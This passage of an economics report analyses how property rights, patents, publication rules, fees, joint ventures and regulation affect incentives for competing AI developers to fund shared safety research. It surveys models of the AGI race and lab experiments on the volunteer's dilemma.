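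Where voluntary bargaining fails, an arbitrator could impose the efficient decision. Neeman shows that, in a simpler case where everyone knows the factory's profit, the loss the arbitrator must force on anyone shrinks towards zero as the number of residents grows. Residents join willingly, and the factory still makes a profit. This result is more hopeful for large groups than the earlier ones about unanimous agreement, but it requires an authority that can compel the factory to take part.

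Computing power is a convenient AI example because only one party can use a given block of it at a time. Suppose a developer wants a block for its product and an institute wants it for shared safety research. Each privately knows the value of its own use, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The developer's value is its cost of giving up the block. The party with the higher value should use the block, which gives an average surplus of 66.7.

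If the developer owns the whole block, this is the earlier seller-and-buyer problem, which takes a subsidy of 16.7 to solve. If each party owns half, and half a block is worth half as much as a whole one, no subsidy is needed. Any split that gives each party between about 21% and 79% also works. Each party might end up buying or selling, so it gains less from exaggerating in one direction. Neeman reports a similar scheme by William Samuelson, in which two firms bid for a right to pollute and the winner pays the loser half of the average bid.

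### Giving someone an option to buy

Dworczak and Muir (2023), in *A mechanism-design approach to property rights*, treat property rights as something to design. In their model, an agent decides whether to make an investment that raises the resource's value to the agent. A principal later sets the terms on which the agent can use the resource. A designer can protect the agent beforehand by offering a menu of rights, each consisting of an amount of control and a price. Full ownership is the right to the whole resource for free, and an option to own is the right to buy all of it at a fixed price.

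The best menu provably never needs more than two items, and one can always be an option to own. The second might be a cash payment or a free right to part of the resource, and this second item helps only when investing is expensive. If the agent has no investment to make, a single option is enough. The result depends on the principal always setting the terms of trade, so it fits a government or a large developer dealing with a small research group better than two equals.

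In a simple example, a research group can spend 10 on tools for one developer's model. If it does, access to the model will be worth between 0 and 100 to the group, with every value equally likely, and only the group will know the value. Without the tools, access is worth nothing. Providing access costs the developer 40, which everyone knows.

| The group's right | Does it build the tools? | It uses access if worth more than | Total surplus |
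|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | – | 0 |
| Option to buy access at 40 | Yes | 40 | 8 |
| Free access | Yes | 20 | 6 |

Without a right to access, the group expects the developer to charge 70. It would then gain only 4.5 on average, less than the tools cost, so it doesn't build them. With a right to free access, it builds the tools but sometimes uses access that is worth less to it than the 40 it costs the developer. The developer can offer to buy back the right, but its best offer is 20, so the group keeps access too often. The option gives the group enough reason to invest and makes it take the developer's cost into account.

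Dworczak and Muir use the same approach to explain renewable radio frequency licences, advance purchase commitments for vaccines, and patent offices' use of a review standard that doesn't depend on how profitable a product is. A fixed option price is simple to enforce, but somebody has to choose it before knowing the circumstances.

Choosing the price is harder when the cost of access is private. Segal and Whinston, in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, show that with two parties, the option price that minimizes the subsidy is the resource's average value to the party that doesn't hold the option. Under this rule, the institute would have the right to take the block of computing power for 50.

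| Default control of the block | Surplus if nobody bargains | Subsidy needed for the first best |
|---|---|---|
| Developer owns it | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Institute can take it for 50 | 62.5 | 4.2 |
| Each owns half | 50.0 | 0 |

Without any bargaining, the option does nearly as well as full ownership does with the best possible unsubsidised bargaining, which produces 64.1. Half-ownership does better than the option if the parties can bargain efficiently, but worse if they can't bargain at all. However, Segal and Whinston find that an option priced very close to either end of the range does slightly worse than ordinary ownership, so an option with a prohibitive price may be worse than no option.

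### Patents and unpublished findings

These models were not built for AI, but they can help with the choice between owning a finished method and giving it away. Return to A and B, each deciding once whether to do research worth 60 to both. Suppose that whoever does it gets a patent and can charge the other a fee of f. If both do the research, neither can charge. A developer then produces when its cost is below

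t = (60 + f) / 1.6

With no fee, this is the earlier cut-off of 37.5.

| Fee | Cut-off | Nobody does it | Both do it | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (public domain) | 37.5 | 39% | 14% | 59.1 |
| 30 | 56.3 | 19% | 32% | 65.4 |
| 60 | 75.0 | 6% | 56% | 56.3 |

A moderate fee helps because it rewards the developer that does the research. If the fee equals the other developer's entire benefit, both do the research so often that the duplicated cost outweighs the gain. The calculation also assumes that everyone will pay the fee. A university group that values the method at 20 would go without it at a price of 30, even though letting the group use it would cost nothing. Patents therefore look most useful when the users are a few developers whose benefits are easy to estimate, and least useful for basic methods with many small users.

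Unpublished findings raise a different problem, because the work is done and only the cost of releasing it remains. Suppose publication would be worth 60 to others, and the developer's private cost of publishing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. That cost includes cleaning up the code, checking for sensitive details and lost staff time. The developer should publish whenever it is below 60.

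| Rule | Developer publishes if its cost is below | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Developer owns the finding, others offer 30 | 30 | 13.5 |
| Others can demand publication for 50 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Developer must publish or pay 60 | 60 | 18.0 |

The third rule achieves the first best without negotiation because the party that knows the cost makes the choice and faces a price equal to the known benefit to others. The second rule gives the choice to the others, who can't tell when publication is too expensive. A funder could get the same decisions as the third rule by paying the developer 60 to publish, but it would spend 36 on average. A developer wouldn't volunteer for the publish-or-pay rule after completing the work, so a funder would have to include it in the original grant or a government would have to require it. A developer that expected this obligation might also do less research.

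The rule works only if someone knows that a hidden finding exists. It also treats secrecy as a matter of release costs, but a developer may want secrecy because publication would help its competitors.

### Developers, joint bodies, government institutes and the public domain

No single owner is best for all the assets that safety research uses. In these models, the best owner of each asset depends mainly on who benefits, whose work is hardest to replace, and how likely later negotiations are to fail.

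| Owner | Conditions that favor it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its work matters most, or the result improves its own product | Others pay too much for access or don't get it |
| Joint body | A few members must all contribute, and can bargain reliably | One member blocks the rest |
| Government institute | It values the shared result most and can use it independently | Developers contribute less if it ignores their needs |
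| Public domain | Someone has already paid for the work, and many can use it | Nobody earns a reward for producing it |

Developer ownership seems most defensible for the model itself, because the developer's engineers know how to run it and much of its value is commercial. Outside testers can have an option to buy access at roughly the cost of providing it, or a right to a fixed amount of testing with more available by agreement. Either arrangement gives them a reason to build tools without giving them control of the model. Only the developer knows what its computing power costs to provide, and one use displaces another, so a reserved share or an option to buy at the average cost is easier to justify than a right to unlimited free use.

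A joint body suits work that compares several developers' models. If each member must consent before the body can use the results, none can take the others' work and leave. Developers also have more reason to join, since those that refuse get nothing from the body's work. But a body that promises to publish everything can't withhold its results from developers that refuse to join, so it would need members that value the work enough to pay for it, or an outside subsidy. For routine decisions, a large joint body should probably use majority votes instead of giving each member a veto.

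Evaluation data is better suited to ownership by a government institute. Test questions have to stay hidden from developers, so the public domain and ownership by the tested developer are both poor fits. The institute also has a broader interest in accurate tests than any one developer does. The case for institute ownership is weaker if the institute can dictate terms to developers, for the reason Schmitz gives. If the institute takes nearly all the gains from every later agreement, developers have little reason to contribute expertise to tests that it also owns.

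If others can use a general method without the provider's help, putting it in the public domain avoids later negotiations and the exclusion of small users. Someone still has to pay for the work, but a funder that buys the result can publish it immediately.

Separate payments could serve some of the purposes that these models assign to ownership. *Two Remarks on the Property-Rights Literature* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) points out that this literature assumes, among other things, that parties can always renegotiate and that they don't mind risk. It also gives conditions under which the best contract specifies only who owns what. If a developer and an institute can specify even part of the work in advance, such as a number of tests or a publication date, they can pay for that part directly and use ownership to settle the rest.

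## Developers who compete with one another

A and B have so far been indifferent to each other's success. Real developers sell competing products, so if a safety method makes B's product more reliable, some of A's customers may switch to B. Suppose each developer still gains 60 from having the result but loses 20 if its rival has it.

Ordinary competition can produce a loss of this size. In Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain, firms sell similar products, and each firm's unit cost includes the cost of safety accidents. If two firms' products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and each firm has a unit cost of 0.4, Tsoy's formula gives each a profit of 45.9, scaled up by a thousand. If only one firm has a safety method that cuts its unit cost to 0.3, its profit rises by 29.1 and the other's falls by 9.6. If both have the method, each gains 16.6. The second firm's loss when only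 the first has the method is about a third of the first firm's gain, the same proportion as 20 to 60.

### Compulsory sharing and secrecy

When both developers have the result, each gains 40, for a total of 80. When only one has it, the owner gains 60 and its rival loses 20, for a total of 40. Sharing is still best for the pair, and the research is worth doing whenever the lower of the two developers' costs is below 80, which happens 96% of the time. The first best falls from 86.7 to 46.9.

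Consider a rule that gives every result to both developers at once, without payment. A developer that does the research now gains 40 instead of 60, because it equips its rival as well. The cut-off for doing the research becomes

t = 40(1 − t/100)

which gives 28.6. Nobody does the research 51% of the time, compared with 39% without rivalry, so both developers have the result 49% of the time.

Now suppose developers may keep their results secret. Neither can benefit from the other's work, so neither has a reason to wait for it. A developer still loses 20 if its rival succeeds, whether or not it does the research itself, so it does the research whenever its cost is below 60. Each developer has the result 60% of the time, but 36% of the time both pay for the same work.

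| | Nobody does it | Each developer has it | Both do it | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory sharing, no rivalry | 39% | 61% | 14% | 59.1 |
| Compulsory sharing, rivalry | 51% | 49% | 8% | 31.0 |
| Secrecy, no rivalry | 16% | 60% | 36% | 36.0 |
| Secrecy, rivalry | 16% | 60% | 36% | 12.0 |

Without rivalry, sharing and secrecy spread the result about equally widely, but sharing costs much less. With rivalry, secrecy spreads it further but wastes a lot of money. *Cooperation in R&D* (Bhattacharya, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar pattern in older models of commercial research, in which each firm may spend less than would be best for society while the industry as a whole spends too much, because firms repeat each other's work.

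The surplus in the table counts only the developers' benefits and costs. Secrecy looks better if the public also gains each time a developer has the result. When that gain exceeds about 86 per developer, secrecy comes out ahead, because more developers have the result and the added public benefit outweighs the cost of duplicated work.

Some of the 20 that a developer loses may be a gain for somebody else. If A loses the 20 because customers get a better deal from B, society is no poorer, and the total benefit of a shared result is still 120. On that assumption, the first-best surplus in the example is 86.7. Free-riding with public costs lowers it to 79.2, adding private costs lowers it to 59.1, and adding rivalry under compulsory sharing lowers it to 50.6. Rivalry is therefore a somewhat larger obstacle to shared research than free-riding and a much smaller one than private costs. But this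 comparison depends on the order in which the obstacles are added. If rivalry comes before private costs, each lowers the surplus by about 14.

### When sharing needs a payment

Once A has the result, passing it to B costs A 20 and brings B 60. A won't give it away, but any fee between 20 and 60 leaves both better off. Like the patent fee, it also rewards the developer that does the research. If the developer without the result pays a fee of f, the cut-off is

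t = (40 + f) / 1.4

| Fee | Nobody does it | Both do it | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 8% | 31.0 |
| 20 | 33% | 18% | 35.5 |
| 40 | 18% | 33% | 32.7 |
| 60 | 8% | 51% | 22.4 |

A fee of 20, which just compensates the owner for helping its rival, is close to the best for the two developers. Negotiation would probably produce a higher fee, which would be 40 if they split the gain from sharing equally. That fee leads to more research but also a lot of duplication. Either fee is far better for them than secrecy, which leaves a surplus of 12.

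These deals assume that B knows how much its success would hurt A. If only A knows, B faces the same pricing problem as the funder. If A's loss is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 60, B does best to offer 30, and A refuses half the time, although sharing would always have been worthwhile.

In some cases, no fee works. If each developer lost 70 when its rival had the result, A would want at least 70 for it and B would pay at most 60. Sharing would make the pair worse off, so only the benefit to outsiders could justify it. A government would then have to pay for the sharing or compel it.

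At the other extreme, a developer may want its rival to be safer. Suppose an accident at B would cost A 600, because customers would lose trust in all such systems and regulators would restrict everyone. If the result lowers the chance of that accident by five percentage points, A gains 30 when B has it. After subtracting the 20 in lost sales, A is still 10 ahead, so it would share the result for free and no sharing rule is needed. Money is still useful for getting the research done, since each developer would rather the other did it. With a net benefit of 70 each, the cut-off is 41.2, and nobody does the research 35% of the time.

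Whether a rule about sharing has to include payments depends on which is larger, the business a developer loses to a safer rival or the harm it would suffer from that rival's accidents. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made an early version of this argument without a formal model. They expect cooperation on safety to be easier when developers trust each other, gain a lot from mutual cooperation, lose a lot if everyone cuts corners, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by exploiting another's cooperation. They acknowledge that their worry about racing depends on an advantage to being first, which some markets lack because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

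The balance may differ from one result to the next. A method for preventing a disaster that would bring new laws for all developers is a good candidate for free release, but a method for reducing embarrassing errors in customer service probably isn't, since such errors drive customers away from a developer's rivals.

### Rivalry and the decision to join an agreement

A and B could also agree beforehand to share both the cost and the result. Rivalry reduces the agreement's value but can also make refusing it less attractive.

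Suppose each developer already knows its cost. Under the efficient rule, the developer with the lower cost does the research if that cost is below 80, and both use the result. Information rents average 14.9 per developer. Subtracting both developers' rents from the surplus of 46.9 leaves 17.1, so the agreement can guarantee each developer about 8.5, even if its cost is 100.

| If one developer refuses | A refuser with a cost of 100 expects | Subsidy needed |
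|---|---|---|
| Nobody does the research | 0 | None |
| The other may do it and keep it secret | −12 | None |
| The other may do it but has to publish | 16 | 14.9 |

In the middle row, the other developer does the research whenever its cost is below 60, and the refuser loses 20 without getting anything. In the last row, the other developer does the research only if its cost is below 40, but the refuser then gets the result free. Developers can therefore stay out and still benefit, as they can with a joint body that publishes everything.

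The body could instead charge a fee for its results to competing developers that stay out, and let small research groups use them free. The example assumes that these developers care about falling behind on safety. If customers and regulators can't tell which products are safer, exclusion is a weak threat.

### Knowledge that a rival may be hiding

A competitor can hide any useful findings it already has, as well as its costs. An agreement has to give it a reason to reveal those findings.

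d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet (2000), in *Bargaining and Sharing Innovative Knowledge*, study two firms racing for a patent that only the first inventor gets. One firm has better research knowledge, and only it knows how much better. It can pass on some or all of this knowledge, which makes its rival faster. It can't claim to know more than it does, because the rival would discover the bluff.

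For example, suppose the patent is worth 100 and the discount rate is 10% a year. The leader's knowledge gives it an invention rate of 0.3 per year, while the follower's rate is 0.1. Without sharing, the race is worth 60 to the leader and 20 to the follower. If the leader reveals everything, both have a rate of 0.3 and the race is worth 42.9 to each. The total rises from 80 to 85.7 because someone will make the invention sooner, but the leader loses 17.1.

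A licence fee can make up for what the leader loses by sharing its research. If the follower promises to pay 40% of the prize if it wins, the leader breaks even by revealing everything. At 53%, the leader gets the whole gain from sharing. Any rate in between makes both better off.

D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that, with fees of this kind, the leader does best by disclosing everything it knows, however much that is. If the leader in the example revealed only enough to raise the follower's rate to 0.2, the fee schedule that just compensates it for full disclosure would leave it with 58.3 instead of 60. A fee that would satisfy a weaker leader is too small for a stronger one, which has more to lose by helping a rival.

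The party that makes the offers gets the gain from sharing. If the follower makes them, it learns everything the leader knows and leaves the leader no better off than before. The uninformed side does much better here than when it buys research from a provider whose cost is private. A provider can exaggerate its cost, but the leader can only hide knowledge, which doesn't benefit it in this model.

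The result may not carry over to safety research, because the fee depends on the follower winning a prize, and a safety method may never lead to one. The prize gives a court evidence that the knowledge was useful and gives the follower money to pay the fee. If the follower instead pays a fee that doesn't depend on its success, the leader may prefer partial disclosure, especially when it is far ahead. The model also assumes that the knowledge already exists, so it doesn't cover whether the prospect of sharing would have discouraged the leader from acquiring it.

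Fees that rise with use create another problem, because they would discourage a rival from applying a safety method to every conversation or transaction. An upfront fee avoids this. Bhattacharya and colleagues explain that an inventor outside the industry often does better with an upfront fee, while an inventor that also sells the product may prefer a royalty on each unit its rivals sell, because the royalty raises their costs and gives the inventor an advantage over them.

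An inventor with a big enough advantage won't license its invention, because it can take the whole market. This could happen with a safety method if regulators demanded a standard that only one developer knew how to meet. The standard could then make the method more valuable and less likely to spread, unless regulators also required the developer to offer licences.

### Research joint ventures

Instead of licensing, competitors could do the research together. d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet (1998), in *Knowledge as a public good*, examine a joint venture in which each firm privately holds some useful knowledge. The firms first decide how much of it to reveal. Each then chooses how hard to work, and more knowledge lowers the cost of a given level of effort. Firms observe only what the others reveal and which firms succeed, not each other's original knowledge or effort.

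This is close to a model of private costs, since a firm's hidden knowledge determines how cheaply it can work. But payments for revealing that knowledge must not weaken the firm's incentive to work afterwards, because a firm already paid in full for sharing might do nothing more.

d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a contract can solve both problems without outside money, if each firm's knowledge says nothing about what the others know and some technical conditions hold. The firms reveal everything and work as hard as they would with full information. Payments depend on what each firm reveals and on who succeeds.

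Firms may again be unwilling to participate. When every firm's knowledge adds something, the contract guarantees firms an expected gain only if they sign before acquiring their knowledge. A firm that already knows its method is unusually valuable might refuse. The guarantee is much stronger when only the best-informed firm's knowledge matters, because the contract can then give that firm the surplus without leaving any firm with an expected loss, even after all the firms have shared what they know.

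A joint venture on interpretability would probably be of the more difficult kind, because both developers would contribute. One may know how to find features in a model, and another how to test whether they matter. In the 1998 model, the venture also receives the whole value of a success and divides it among its members. The model leaves out the customers that members may later take from each other.

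In *Coordinating Research Through Research Joint Ventures*, Gandal and Scotchmer (1993) consider firms that privately know their research ability. In their model, a joint venture can get every firm to invest the amount that maximises joint profit, using payments that balance and leave no firm better off staying out. Balanced payments and voluntary participation usually conflict, but they are compatible here because payments can depend on later evidence of each firm's ability.

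This works much like a funder's deposit and reward for success. A member that claims to be very able gets more of the work, and pays the others if its results don't match the claim. But Gandal and Scotchmer find that the conflict returns if members can hide both their ability and their investment, because the venture can't tell which of the two caused a poor result.

This suggests that a safety joint venture should measure what its members contribute. Members could do the work on a shared computing cluster that records usage, and assign named staff to the project for fixed periods. These records wouldn't show whether a company had sent its best people, but they would be easier to check than a company's claim about how much it lost because the work delayed its products.

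Sovinsky points out in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* that many members of research joint ventures compete with each other, so they might also use the venture to keep prices high. A safety body that pools its members' results needs information about their methods and tests, but not about their prices or release plans.

Membership could also be compulsory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses requiring AI developers to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would have a reason to fund research that reduces claims, so the requirement would in effect force developers into a joint venture on safety research. Developers could no longer refuse to join, but the mutual would still have to decide who inside it should do the research and find out what the work would cost them.

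### Speed against safety

Most economic models of AI competition are about how much each company spends on the safety of its own system. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

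If a fixed amount of resources is spread over more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. As a simple illustration, suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. Going 1% faster raises that chance by about 0.5% of its previous value when there are two equal firms, and by about 0.9% when there are ten. Speed therefore brings a larger proportional gain when there are more firms, while the reward for safety does not increase similarly.

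When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose the winner gains 100 if all goes well, and there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of two firms 200. The expected value of winning is −20. If one firm races, the other expects −80 if it stays out and −50 if it joins with an even chance of winning. Joining is therefore better for that firm, even though each would get 0 if both stayed out.

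Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but their effect on risk changes at the same critical number of firms. Below that number, firms with more resources can spend more on both safety and speed, so limiting their computing power may increase risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments to go slower, or a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. One firm's commitment to go slower works partly because its rivals slow down in response.

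In this model, a catastrophe would affect all firms, but each firm's safety work protects only its own system. If the model included shared research, a method that every firm could use would reduce the danger from whichever one won, so even a firm with little chance of winning would benefit from it. But a firm that put scarce resources into the method could not use them to go faster, while its rivals would get the method without slowing down.

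In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) treat safety as something all firms share. Two firms choose how fast to advance and can change speed at any time. A common safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

The firms may race at full speed, or pace themselves so that they don't get too far ahead of the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which firms respond to current capabilities and safety. Racing is the only such equilibrium when the danger is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, both are possible, and the firms may end up racing because each expects the other to. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater, or the firms are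 more patient.

Faster safety progress lowers the risk of disaster at which two competing firms jointly prefer pacing to racing. In a simplified case, suppose profits grow 10% a year when both firms advance at full speed, but safety can keep up with only half that speed. If the firms slow down to match safety, profits grow 5% a year. Assuming racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, the firms jointly prefer pacing when that risk is above 5%. If research lets safety keep up with 80% of full speed, profits under pacing grow 8% a year, and the firms prefer pacing when the risk is above 2%.

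Shared safety research would therefore help in two ways, by making a given capability safer and by reducing what developers lose by holding back. It wouldn't guarantee that they hold back, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as firms can advance capabilities.

The model also covers firms that can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before releasing them. A longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Tests that reveal a firm's internal capabilities sooner could therefore benefit all the firms, although each might prefer that only its rivals took them. However, nobody in the model does the safety research or pays for it, and the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do.

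### Safety work passed down the supply chain

In Tsoy's model, the supplier of a language model pays for safety training that all its competing customers can use. Each of those firms can then add training that benefits only itself. The model covers ordinary failures such as toxic answers and bad legal advice, not catastrophes. It assumes that all the firms have the same costs and that everyone knows them.

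The supplier does its safety training before it bargains with each firm over an access fee, so any shortfall in that training resembles the hold-up problem and doesn't come from private information. Competition between the supplier's customers complicates this further. In the numerical case above, a firm gains 29.1 if it alone becomes safer but only 16.6 if its rival does too.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment whether it applies to the AI supplier or to the firms that build on the supplier's AI. But a strict standard reduces profits, so firms may adopt AI more slowly and the supplier may leave the market.

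*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a standard can even reduce safety. In its model, a general-purpose developer first brings its system to some level of safety, and a specialist then improves it for a particular use. Suppose they equally split revenue of 4 per unit of safety, and each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the finished product has a safety level of 2.

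If the government requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 1.8, the general-purpose developer can stop investing, because the specialist will have to reach 1.8 by itself. The developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.6, the specialist's falls from 3 to 0.36, and safety falls to 1.8. If the government instead requires the developer to reach 1.1 and the finished product to reach 2.2, safety improves and each company earns 3.19, because each gains from the other's obligation to do more.

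Tsoy's model doesn't have this backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to assumptions about costs and to how the models treat competition and bargaining, so a regulator would need to know which assumptions fit its market. The example from Laufer and colleagues suggests that imposing a duty on the users of shared safety research can weaken the incentive to produce it upstream.

### A fee on cooperation that pays for research

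Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes an organisation that would help developers find partners for sharing computing power, data and technical discoveries. It would charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on alignment research, so the developers' gains from cooperation would fund shared safety research. A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others, and the harm here is that cooperation speeds up the race.

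Participation is voluntary, so developers use the matchmaker if the fee is less than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it alone. After meeting through the matchmaker, two developers might make their next deal directly to avoid the fee. Kapelko's answer is to exclude them from future introductions, which is a strong threat if there are few developers and many future deals.

Kapelko wants to eliminate the "Suicide Region" of an earlier model, a range of circumstances in which developers release a system for fear of losing the race, even though the expected value of releasing it is negative. Whether the region exists depends on the probability that a release is safe. Suppose releasing a system costs the leader 10, a failure costs each developer 100, and the follower gets a quarter of the market. The region then disappears once the probability of a safe release reaches 95%.

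The time this takes depends on the rate of safety learning. In Kapelko's formula, reaching 95% would take about 30 years at a constant rate of 0.1 a year. If the matchmaker's fund added 0.05 to that rate every year, it would take about 9 years. These numbers only illustrate the formula, since nobody has measured how quickly funding improves safety. Developers could also reach the dangerous range before it closes.

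The calculation assumes that deals keep coming and that the research doesn't make systems much more capable. Kapelko stresses the second condition. If too much of the money ends up improving capabilities, each deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety, and a larger matchmaker doesn't help. The whole case for the mechanism therefore depends on separating safety from capabilities, which is difficult.

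Private information about the gains from a deal would barely weaken the fee, because each developer can compare its own gain with the fee, just as a developer facing a publish-or-pay rule compares its private cost with a known price. The matchmaker has to know how much harm a deal would do, which is harder. The fee also can't exceed what developers would pay to arrange the deal themselves, or they will bypass the matchmaker. If the harm is larger than that amount, the fee is too low to prevent damaging deals.

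Spending the fund raises the problem of private costs again. Kapelko assumes that money improves safety learning at a fixed rate, but in practice the matchmaker would have to buy research from providers that know their own costs better than it does.

### When developers disagree about the danger

Charging developers for harm works less well when they and the government disagree about how likely the harm is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a single developer that is more optimistic about the risks than society and whose exact beliefs are private.

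Suppose a product would earn 10 and might do harm of 100. The public thinks the chance of harm is 20%, so the expected harm is 20 and the product should stay off the market. The government makes the developer pay for any harm that occurs. But the developer thinks the chance is 5%, expects to pay 5, and releases the product. The government could quadruple the charge to correct for this optimism. But a less optimistic developer, who thought the chance was 15%, would then expect to pay 60 and would withhold a product earning 30, even though it would be worth releasing by the public's estimate. The government can't set the right charge without knowing each developer's beliefs.

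Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage procedure. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or only a test with a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to approve the product or withdraw it. In their model, this procedure achieves the best outcome for society without revealing what the developer believes.

The choice of policy depends on whether a developer's private view concerns its own costs or the harm to others. Society wants a developer to use what it knows about its own costs, so a regulator can set a price and leave the decision to the developer. Direct control works better when the regulator wants to keep a developer's private optimism about harm to others from driving the decision. A funder of shared safety research may face both situations. It can rely on a developer to judge how cheaply it can run a test, but may not want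 the developer to decide whether the test is necessary.

### The combination that is missing

| Model | Can competitors use the safety work? | What is private |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No | Nothing |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, but it arrives without anyone producing it | New capabilities, for a time, in one version |
| Tsoy | Yes, if the supplier does it | Nothing |
| Laufer and colleagues | A specialist builds on the developer's work | Nothing |
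| Kapelko | Yes | Nothing |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | There is only one developer | Beliefs about risk |

None of these models combines private production costs with shared safety research among competing developers. A search of papers posted since 2025 also found no such model. The closest match was *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which has no formal model of private costs. The search was narrow, so such a model may exist. Fudenberg and Koh mention related work from 2024 by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which firms investing in safety have incomplete information about each other's capabilities rather than costs.

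The older work on joint ventures therefore remains the closest theory, though it needs some changes to fit AI safety. The joint venture that d'Aspremont and colleagues studied in 1998 involves hidden knowledge, costly effort and a result that benefits all its members. Their model leaves out later competition between the members and accidents that harm all of them. It also assumes that firms can't exaggerate what they know. That assumption suits existing safety methods, since a developer can prove it has one by handing it over, but a developer can't prove in the same way that its next method will be expensive.

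## Laboratory experiments with private costs

In theory, two developers leave shared research undone more often when their costs are private than when their costs are public. Testing this on real developers would require knowing their costs. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the costs and can see exactly when people choose differently from what the theory predicts.

### Pairs in which one volunteer is enough

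*Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment* (Healy and Pate, 2018) is the closest laboratory match to the running example. Healy and Pate had 144 undergraduates play 24 rounds in groups of two or six, with new, anonymous partners each round. Everyone in a group received $1 if at least one member volunteered, and nothing otherwise. Volunteering cost either 20 or 60 cents, with equal odds. In half the sessions, subjects saw the costs in their group, and in the other half they saw only their own. After each round, they learned only whether somebody had volunteered.

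For pairs with private costs, the predicted cut-off rule is to always volunteer at a cost of 20 cents and never at 60. If the other person follows this rule, holding back earns 50 cents on average, while volunteering nets 80 cents at the low cost and 40 cents at the high one.

Subjects volunteered 78% of the time at the low cost and 36% at the high cost. Few followed the rule strictly. Only 10 of the 72 who played in pairs, across both kinds of session, never volunteered at 60 cents, so at most 10 of the 36 with private costs can have followed the rule throughout.

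Some of the gap between predicted and observed contributions may be error. When the prediction is "always" or "never", mistakes can only move the observed rate in one direction. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996) separate a person's cut-off rule from the noise around it, and point out that people contribute little or nothing beyond the prediction in experiments where errors can go in both directions. To measure the rule, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, gave each subject a new, randomly drawn cost of contributing after every decision.

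Healy and Pate's results also show how much it helps to know whose cost is lower. The table gives the outcomes that their volunteering rates imply for pairs with one low-cost and one high-cost person.

| Who volunteers | Costs public | Costs private |
|---|---|---|
| Only the low-cost person | 77% | 47% |
| Only the high-cost person | 1% | 9% |
| Both | 14% | 29% |
| Neither | 7% | 15% |

Low-cost subjects did most of the volunteering in both cases, but hiding the costs doubled how often both subjects volunteered and how often neither did. The theory predicts no such effect here, because a low-cost person should volunteer and a high-cost person should hold back whether or not they can see each other's costs. It predicts that private costs cause failures when both people have high costs, because each holds back in case the other has a low cost. Such pairs should always have failed, but they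 failed only about 43% of the time because many high-cost subjects volunteered anyway.

The next table covers all combinations of costs. The earnings are per person per round, worked out from the predicted and observed rates.

| | Failure, predicted | Failure, observed | Cents earned, predicted | Cents earned, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, public costs | 10% | 18.5% | 75 | 67 |
| Pairs, private costs | 25% | 21% | 65 | 60 |
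| Groups of six, public costs | 21% | 14% | 73 | 78 |
| Groups of six, private costs | 30% | 19% | 65 | 72 |

Private information therefore made failure more common, but by much less than predicted, especially in pairs. Earnings fell by about 6 cents a round in both group sizes, which was closer to the predicted losses of 10 and 8 cents. Healy and Pate estimate a larger loss of $2.42 over the 24 rounds, or 10 cents a round, using a regression that adjusts for subjects' characteristics.

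Subjects volunteered more often when costs were private, as Weesie's theory allows. They volunteered 57% of the time instead of 48% in pairs, and 36% instead of 27% in groups of six. In pairs, much of the extra volunteering came from people with high costs or duplicated their partner's effort.

### Larger groups

When everyone has the same publicly known cost, theory predicts that larger groups fail more often. With a cost of 20 cents and a benefit of $1, the predicted failure rate is 4% for a pair and 14% for a group of six, and approaches 20% as the group grows. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested this kind of prediction on groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*. As predicted, each person volunteered less in a larger group, but larger groups failed less often.

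Healy and Pate found the same, whether costs were private or public. In *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, Ginzburg (2025) calls this the typical experimental result and suggests that it could arise if contributing takes attention and sometimes fails, so that success depends smoothly on effort.

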